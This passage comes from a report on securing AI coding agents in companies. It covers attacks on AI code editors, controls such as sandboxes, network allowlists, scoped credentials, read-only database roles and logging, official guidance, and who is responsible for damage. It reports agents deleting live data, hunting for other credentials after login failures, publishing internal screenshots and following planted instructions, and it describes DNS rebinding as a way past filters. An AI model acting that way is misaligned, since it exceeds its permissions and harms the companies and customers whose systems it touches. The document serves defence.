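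These weaknesses affect many products. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 30+ Flaws in AI Coding Tools Enabling Data Theft* (2025), the researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 flaws over six months, 24 of which are in the CVE catalogue. At least one general method of attack worked on every AI code editor he tested. Some of the flaws depended on the user letting the agent edit files without approval.

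Even after a fix, the developer may still be the main barrier to an attack. In the summer of 2025, AWS responded to data-leak flaws in Amazon Q by requiring a person to confirm certain commands (AWS, 2025). This is better than running them without asking, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes another Amazon Q flaw that could let a malicious project run commands once the developer had agreed to trust it. AWS has since released a corrected version.

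### How much of the harm depended on the agent

One way to judge an agent's role in an attack is to consider what the same malicious code would have done on a machine without an agent.

| Attack | Known outcome | What depended on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension | No changes to customer systems | The planned deletion, though an extension can delete files itself |
| Nx packages | Over 2,000 credentials and 6,700 private repositories exposed | Fewer than 100 of the working credentials |
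| `dforge-mcp` | No confirmed victim | A reason to start the server |
| OpenClaw plugin | Credentials and prompts at risk | The exposure of prompts |
| Tensorlake kit | Removed soon after detection | Nothing, apart from some of the files it looked for |
| Instruction file for Codex | Blocked before installation | The whole attack |
| Claude Code extension | Up to 5,000 users affected; machine details sent | The stored sessions that let the attackers into Cursor's systems |

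Any malicious package or extension with the same reach would have caused nearly all the confirmed harm. The two attacks that relied most on an agent's actions, on Amazon Q and Codex, did no known damage. Wiz suggests this is because using an agent adds steps that can fail, although it can also make malware more flexible and harder to detect. An ordinary script that looks for well-known credential files is more predictable.

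This evidence probably understates the risk from agents. When an agent follows planted instructions, its actions appear under the developer's account, and the company may record them as the developer's mistake. A malicious package leaves a file that researchers can find and count, so it is much more likely to appear in a public report.

Only half of the Nx victims also had an agent installed, whereas in a company that installs one for every developer, such an attack could use agents on nearly every machine it reached. If all the Nx victims had had an agent and the failure rate had stayed the same, the agents might have found up to about 200 working credentials, still no more than a tenth of the total. That share could rise as agents become more capable, or fall if they get better at refusing such requests.

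## Company controls, official guidance and responsibility

A company can decide what a coding agent can access, which credentials it holds and who approves changes to production, even though it can't retrain the agent's underlying model. Most of these controls existed before coding agents.

Two companies that sell agents have described how they control their own. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the settings the company applied to its staff in May. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in the service behind Amazon's Kiro. Both accounts show which controls well-informed companies choose, but neither reports how many harmful actions those controls stopped.

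### Managed settings

OpenAI's administrators set requirements for Codex that developers can't override. Under one requirement, developers can restrict Codex to reading files or also let it write in approved folders, but they can't turn the sandbox off. Bypass mode is therefore unavailable, and the company doesn't have to rely on developers to avoid it.

Standard settings cause problems for developers whose work doesn't fit them, such as someone who tests network software and needs connections that the company normally blocks. OpenAI can vary the settings by team, user group or environment, but somebody has to maintain the variants, and every exception adds another chance of a mistake.

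Managed settings cover only the products and accounts a company manages. OpenAI requires its staff to log in to Codex through its workspace, so they can't use a personal account in the managed copy. This requirement doesn't stop a developer from installing another vendor's agent.

There is little evidence of how effective managed settings are at scale. Anthropic reports that Garner Health used them to make the automated permission check the default for all 550 employees, but gives no figures on what changed afterwards. In a company of 50,000 developers, a setting that reaches 98 percent of laptops still leaves 1,000 without it. Salomon and colleagues recommend retesting every affected configuration before treating such a gap as closed.

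### Sandboxes and network allowlists

A sandbox is most useful when an agent is mistaken about where its action will take effect. A sandbox limited to the test folder would probably have stopped the agent that deleted live files through links in that folder, because the operating system checks a file's actual location. Codex's sandbox also makes the project's `.codex` folder read-only, so the agent can't loosen the settings stored there.

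Some companies run the agent in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own files, and turn off the agent's sandbox inside it. The container protects the rest of the laptop, but OpenAI warns that a malicious project can still steal anything inside it, including the credentials for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The container therefore doesn't protect a production password that someone copies into it for convenience.

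A *network allowlist* specifies the addresses an agent may contact. When OpenAI's staff use Codex, it can contact expected addresses without approval, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and can't contact a few, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com. An allowlist can stop an agent from sending a stolen key to an unknown server or connecting to a production database that isn't on the list.

A filter that allows only approved addresses can't stop the agent from misusing one of them. The agents that published internal screenshots put them on GitHub, which most developers need. An attacker may also get around a filter that checks names with *DNS rebinding*, in which a harmless-looking name points to one address when the filter checks it and to another when the agent connects. Codex's filter reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, so OpenAI advises companies worried about these attacks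 to add a firewall at a lower level.

Companies should be careful about copying OpenAI's example settings. One setting lets Codex contact programs on the developer's machine, which is useful for testing a website. According to OpenAI's documentation, it can also widen access to private network addresses, where companies often keep databases. Another lets Codex inspect a computing cluster by running `kubectl get` outside the sandbox without approval. That command changes nothing, but it can display stored passwords if the developer's account is allowed to read them.

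These limits inconvenience developers when a download fails or an unfamiliar address brings up a prompt. Developers also see fewer prompts, but Anthropic's figure for that drop measures convenience, not the damage the sandbox prevented. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network limits block or interrupt its developers, but hasn't published the numbers.

### Short-lived and narrow credentials

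Limiting a credential's lifetime protects against different failures than limiting its scope. If a thief copies a token that expires after an hour, it won't work the next day. Expiry would have helped many victims of the Nx attack, whose leaked GitHub tokens kept working for more than a day.

Token expiry would not have helped PocketOS, because the deletion took only nine seconds. The company needed a token that Railway would have accepted for its intended job but refused for deleting a volume. A company worried mainly about overeager actions by agents should therefore limit what its tokens can do before limiting how long they last.

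The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written with agencies from four other countries, recommends both. Agents should get *just-in-time credentials*, which are issued when a privileged task begins and expire when it ends.

OpenAI keeps Codex's login and MCP credentials in the operating system's protected store instead of a plain file. In May 2026, the password-manager company 1Password announced an add-on for Codex that goes further. According to the news site TechInformed, it passes a password directly to the program that needs it, without writing it to disk or showing it to the model. This approach would address the problem of Claude Code saving passwords in its settings file, as long as developers stopped typing passwords into commands.

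1Password's technology chief told TechInformed that just-in-time credentials, which her company sells, are "the only viable security model". David Girvin, a researcher at the security firm Sumo Logic, objected that a vault controls who holds a secret but "says nothing about what an autonomous agent does with that access". He is right about that limit, because an agent that never sees the database password can still use an approved program to empty the database. If the agent is allowed to choose which program receives the password, it may also be able to choose one that prints it.

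Short credential lifetimes guard against theft, but they could also cause more overeager actions by agents. When a credential expires halfway through a task, the agent's login fails, and agents at Anthropic and PocketOS responded to login problems by looking for another credential. To prevent this, the system should renew a valid credential automatically or tell the agent to stop and ask.

### A separate identity for the agent

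A separate identity gives the agent its own login, linked to the developer it works for. The company can then give the agent fewer rights than the developer has and withdraw them without locking the developer out.

Giving the agent a separate identity with limited permissions could have reduced the damage in the AWS case, where employees said AI tools received the same permissions as the person using them. This works only if the agent can't also get the developer's credentials, such as saved passwords, because it could use them to gain the developer's access.

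The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a registry of approved agents, checked regularly against the agents that are running. For a company with 50,000 developers, that could mean 50,000 more identities to create, review and remove when people leave. The company could use one identity per team to save work, but then it couldn't tell from its logs which developer's agent had acted.

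Many services aren't ready for this. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53 percent relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5 percent used OAuth, a standard that lets one program act for a person with limited permissions. OpenAI's forced login doesn't solve the problem, because identifying the developer to OpenAI doesn't identify the agent to the company's database.

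### Working with a database

At the online shop, one password let the agent test a change, look at live orders and alter the live tables. The shop can split these permissions so that no single login allows all three.

#### A masked copy for development

A shop can copy its database each night and replace the customers' names, addresses and payment details in the copy with invented ones. Developers and agents then get full rights to the copy. If an agent drops a table or leaves fake orders behind, the shop makes another copy. Replit similarly separated development from production after its agent deleted live data.

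Someone has to decide how to mask each new column before it appears in the copy. For example, the new column for delivery notes may contain "leave with Anna at number 12, door code 4471", and a program that replaces the contents of the name column will leave that text unchanged. Testing on a copy may also miss problems that appear only under real traffic, such as a migration that blocks new orders while it runs.

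#### A read-only role for production questions

Some questions need live data. Suppose a developer asks how many orders are waiting for delivery. The agent connects with its own login, `agent_read`, to which an administrator has given one permission:

`GRANT SELECT (id, status, created_at) ON orders TO agent_read;`

The agent can now count the waiting orders, but the database rejects any query for customers' addresses or attempt to add a column. It does so even if the agent has misunderstood the task or is following planted instructions, because the database checks the agent's role, not the reason for the request.

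An agent with a read-only role can still send any data it reads to the model provider, because that data enters its context. A badly written query can also slow the shop down, unless the agent queries a *replica*, a copy that the database keeps up to date. Some databases contain stored functions that change data when a query calls them, so the administrator has to check which functions the role can use.

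The Kiro team relies heavily on read-only access. When an alarm goes off, a program starts an agent, which searches logs and measurements through read-only AWS accounts and posts a diagnosis for the engineer on duty. In Somarouthu's example, the diagnosis took 13 minutes and 35 seconds, and the engineer then decided what to do. Every step is logged, and each claim in the diagnosis links to the query behind it.

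Reads made up 96.9 percent of this agent's tool calls. Somarouthu cites this as a reason the work suits an agent, arguing that reads are safe and the rest "can be gated". The figure shows that an agent can do a valuable production job mostly without write access, but it doesn't measure how safe the job is. About one call in 32 did something other than read, and a single deletion can do serious damage even if thousands of queries are harmless. Reading can also expose passwords or customer data.

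The figure also does not apply to ordinary coding, because this agent's job was to investigate, whereas a coding agent has to change files. The team stores engineers' corrections and gives them to every later session. Somarouthu admits that the program collecting these lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. A bad lesson could therefore mislead many investigations, even though each one had only read access to AWS.

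#### A reviewed script for any change

To add the column in production, the agent writes a migration script and submits it for review. A colleague reads and approves it, and the release system runs it with a login that no developer or agent can use directly. The shop already had this rule, but the agent could bypass it because the settings file contained the release system's password. The shop has to replace that password and keep the new one only in the release system.

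The reviewer may still approve a bad script. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as the number of pull requests grew. An agent might also edit the release system's instructions or start an unapproved release, unless those actions need review too. In an emergency, waiting for a second person can prolong an outage. Salomon and colleagues suggest temporary extra access for such cases, with separate approval before any change to the structure of a production database.

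| Layer | What it would have stopped at the shop | What it still lets through | Cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked copy | Tests that leave fake orders in production | Personal details in free text; faults that appear only under real traffic | Somewhat unrealistic test data |
| Read-only role | The new column and the fake orders | Disclosure of readable data; slow queries | Requests for access to more columns |
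| Reviewed script | A migration that nobody else had seen | A bad script that the reviewer approves | Waiting for a colleague |

After setting this up, somebody should try to add a column to the production database from a developer's machine and confirm that the attempt fails. The company also needs a backup that neither the agent nor the release system can delete, because any layer of protection can fail.

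Peer review takes a lot of staff time, but it requires far fewer decisions than permission prompts do. If each of 50,000 developers needs one production change every ten working days, the company must do 5,000 reviews a day. At 15 minutes each, that is 1,250 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about 156 full-time reviewers. If the same developers each answered 50 prompts a day, they would make 2.5 million decisions. Anthropic says that prompts can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions per developer per day. A company is more likely to get careful attention for 5,000 changes than for 2.5 million commands.

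AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access after the Kiro outage but hasn't published results showing its effect. The technical argument for read-only roles is stronger than the one for review, because a database reliably blocks actions that a role doesn't permit, while a tired reviewer may approve them.

### Logs that connect an action to a request

The shop's database log records the same login, the release system's, whether the developer typed the command, the agent chose it, or the agent was following text in a stranger's bug report.

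Codex can export a fuller record that includes the developer's prompt, the tools the agent used, the results and any network connections the filter allowed or refused. It also includes each approval decision and whether it came from the user or the configuration. At the shop, this record could show that the developer had asked only for a failing test to pass, and that a saved rule had let the migration run.

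OpenAI's security staff use these records when software on a laptop reports something unusual. An AI agent reads the original request, the approvals and the results, then passes its analysis to a person. That person decides whether the event was expected behavior, a harmless mistake or something serious. This should save time, although OpenAI doesn't report how often the analysis is wrong.

A company has to turn on log export before anything goes wrong. As of June 2026, according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex doesn't export these logs by default and hides the text of prompts even when export is on. OpenAI turned on prompt text for its own staff. The cautious default makes sense because prompts can contain source code, passwords and customer data. The attackers who entered Cursor's systems used credentials from stored agent sessions, so a central store of every developer's prompts needs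 its own protection.

The joint guide by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends that agents have no permission to write to their logs, and that a person approve any request to delete them. Otherwise an agent told to free up disk space might delete the record of its own actions along with unneeded files. The agencies also warn that agents produce large, repetitive logs, which makes important entries hard to find.

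Salomon and colleagues point out that better logging can improve an investigation but doesn't reduce the agent's excessive access. If a company can make only one improvement this month, giving the agent a narrower database role is probably better than logging its deletions in more detail.

### Prompting developers or using an automated check

For actions that remain possible, a company can ask the developer, use an automated permission check, or send some actions to each.

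Even allowing for the weaknesses of Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, asking a busy developer would be the better routine choice only if the check were far less reliable than reported. The developer does have information the check doesn't have, such as a colleague's plan to use a database that afternoon. A prompt also creates a record that a named person agreed, though this is of little use if that person didn't read the command.

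The check uses a little extra computing for each action and occasionally blocks legitimate work. A company can also put its own rules in the check. In Codex, an enterprise can replace the part of the check's instructions that describes its own environment, for example to identify production databases. In Claude Code, a company can add actions that the check must always refuse, even when the user asks for them. These always-refused actions already include sending code or credentials to an outside address.

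If the check refuses a command, a developer can still switch to another permission mode or run the command themselves. The check's rules are therefore weak unless managed settings restrict the other modes and the database restricts the developer's own login.

OpenAI uses Codex's optional check for its own staff. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic moved further towards automation by making such a check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. It left the check optional for Enterprise customers and for companies that use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock.

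It is less clear whether the check is now the default for Enterprise customers. On 22 October, Anthropic said their administrators would get an email before the default changed. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* lists the check as the starting mode on every plan by 12 November. The change may have reached Enterprise customers between those dates, or the handbook may have listed it too early. Administrators can avoid the uncertainty by setting the mode themselves, and they can also disable the check.

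A sensible arrangement would have a second model check routine actions and send the riskiest ones, such as production changes, to a colleague of the developer. A colleague who receives one migration with an explanation can judge it better than a developer who sees the same command among 40 harmless ones. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement in a company.

### Deciding who gets an agent

A company can also give agents to fewer people. In autumn 2026 the bank Goldman Sachs limited Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools to its engineers. *Who in your business should have an AI coding agent?* (Heaton, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on internal guidance that the bank updated in October. Traders and bankers who had used the tools to follow clients' trading and model positions lost access, while "strats", who work between trading, research and software engineering, kept it.

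The bank cited no incident. A spokesperson said the bank considers factors "including productivity and risk management" before deciding who keeps a tool. Cost or duplicated work could have mattered as much as security. The decision was still a change of direction, because in July the bank's chief information officer had praised non-technical staff for building tools with AI and passing them to its 12,000 engineers to improve.

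Restricting agents to engineers excludes people who are less likely to recognize a dangerous command or know where a settings file ends up. But engineers usually have more access to production systems than traders do, so agents can still run under the most powerful accounts. And a trader who can no longer automate a report has to wait for an engineer, or may paste the data into a tool that the bank doesn't control.

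Garner Health chose almost the opposite policy, with one managed default for every employee. Neither company has published security results, so the two examples don't show which policy is safer. Heaton, who runs a consultancy that advises on such decisions, suggests a middle course in which smaller firms give agents to developers, decide case by case for everyone else, and name a technical owner before a tool accesses client or financial data. Large companies may find it more useful to base these decisions on what an account can access than on its holder's job title.

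### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice is a guide the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of them, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), announced it on 1 May.

The agencies say organizations should never give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out many existing deployments. A coding agent on a laptop with production passwords has access to critical systems even when its task is low-risk, such as correcting a typo. To follow the advice, a company would have to remove the passwords or keep agents off that laptop.

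The guide supports most of the controls above, including isolation, separate identities, short-lived credentials and human approval where mistakes are costly. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also suggest using a second agent to check tasks against policy. An automated permission check fits that suggestion, but it doesn't satisfy the separate recommendation that a person approve high-impact actions.

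The agencies accept that following this advice would slow companies down somewhat. They recommend putting reversibility and limits on damage ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. They base this advice on general security principles and hypothetical scenarios, without measuring how much each control reduces harm.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a co-author, published its own summary in May. Security.NL's *Brits NCSC* reports the centre's view that people remain responsible for deploying an agent, the access they give it and the consequences. Before an agent is used on real systems, an organization should know who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the centre also tells organizations to start small and plan for failure.

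The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice calls for sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Formal guidance will eventually replace it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In a draft published on 5 February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked how organizations should identify agents and control their access. According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described only a potential project and invited comments. "SI", for super intelligence, replaces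 the "AI" used in the draft. A company that waits for a finished NIST standard before giving its agents separate identities may wait a long time.

| Document or rule | Status | What it means for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guide by five countries' agencies, May 2026 | Advice | A checklist for limiting agents |
| US National Security Agency's guidance on MCP, May 2026 | Advice | Points to check when connecting tools |
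| UK NCSC's interim advice, August 2026 | Advice, until formal guidance replaces it | Sandboxes, oversight and limited access |
| NIST's paper on agent identity, February 2026 | Draft for discussion | No requirements yet |
| US securities regulator's cybersecurity rules | Binding on public companies | Disclosure of material incidents and yearly reports on risk management |

The securities rules, which TechInformed describes, are the only binding item in the table. They weren't written for coding agents and don't require any of the controls in this section. But a public company that lost customer data through an agent might have to disclose the loss, and its annual report must describe how it manages such risks. Advice can also become binding, for instance if a customer writes it into a contract.

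### Who is responsible when an agent causes damage

Vendors often treat an unsafe configuration as the customer's responsibility. Amazon blamed its own Kiro outage on user error, and Microsoft declined a report about VS Code because the developer first has to trust the project. OpenAI gives its riskiest Codex settings names that begin with "dangerously".

There is a reasonable case for holding companies, rather than vendors, responsible for losses in bypass mode. A bank can know that a file called `settings` on one of its laptops contains the password to the payment database, but Anthropic can't. Only the bank can change what that password permits. If vendors had to pay for every loss in bypass mode, they might remove it for careful users too.

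The argument is weaker when the product's design makes the unsafe choice likely or hides it. Claude Code saved passwords in a file without clearly warning the developer, and some tools' approval prompts didn't show which file the agent would change. Vendors know that users approve nearly every prompt, so a vendor that still relies on them can't fairly treat each approval as an informed decision. A vendor can also correct a bad default for all its customers at once.

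There is some case for blaming the developer, who started the agent and may have approved the command. TechInformed reports that GitGuardian made a similar point about leaked credentials, warning against reading the higher leak rate as a simple tool failure, since developers still accept, edit, ignore or push what the agent produces. A developer who deliberately evades a company rule in order to turn off the sandbox should answer for that.

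A developer usually didn't choose the agent, the database role or the number of approval prompts, and may have a manager who expects AI to increase their output. Punishing developers for approving a command they couldn't reasonably understand would also give them a reason to hide mistakes. If a developer reports a near miss, the company can fix the database role before another agent uses it.

The company that deploys the agent is the strongest candidate for overall responsibility, because it benefits from the faster work, decides what the agent can access and can require a second person's approval. The NCSC also favors this allocation. A vendor is still responsible for defects in its product, and a small firm that can't inspect or change the product has a better case against the vendor than a large firm with its own security department.

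Assigning responsibility requires evidence of what happened. If the agent uses the developer's login, a careless developer can blame the agent, and a careful one may be unable to show that the agent acted alone. Ganesan proposes giving each agent its own key, stored in secure hardware, that the company could revoke separately. A person would sign a statement of what the agent may do, and each action would leave a signed record showing whether it fell within those limits and whether a person had specifically approved it.

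The design would make disputes easier to settle, but its records of local file edits would still depend on the agent's own software. An administrator could also stop the recording, although this would leave a gap in the records. A signature shows only that somebody approved an action, not that they understood it.

Automated permission checks make it even harder to assign responsibility. When a developer approves a command at a prompt, their approval is at least recorded in the log. An automated check instead relies on a vendor's model to approve the command, under rules that the company may have edited and for a task that the developer described in one sentence. If that command deletes a customer table, the developer can say they never saw it, the company can say it used the recommended default, and the vendor can point to its advice that people review high-stakes production changes. A company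 can settle part of this beforehand by naming the person who accepts the risk for each production system that agents can reach.
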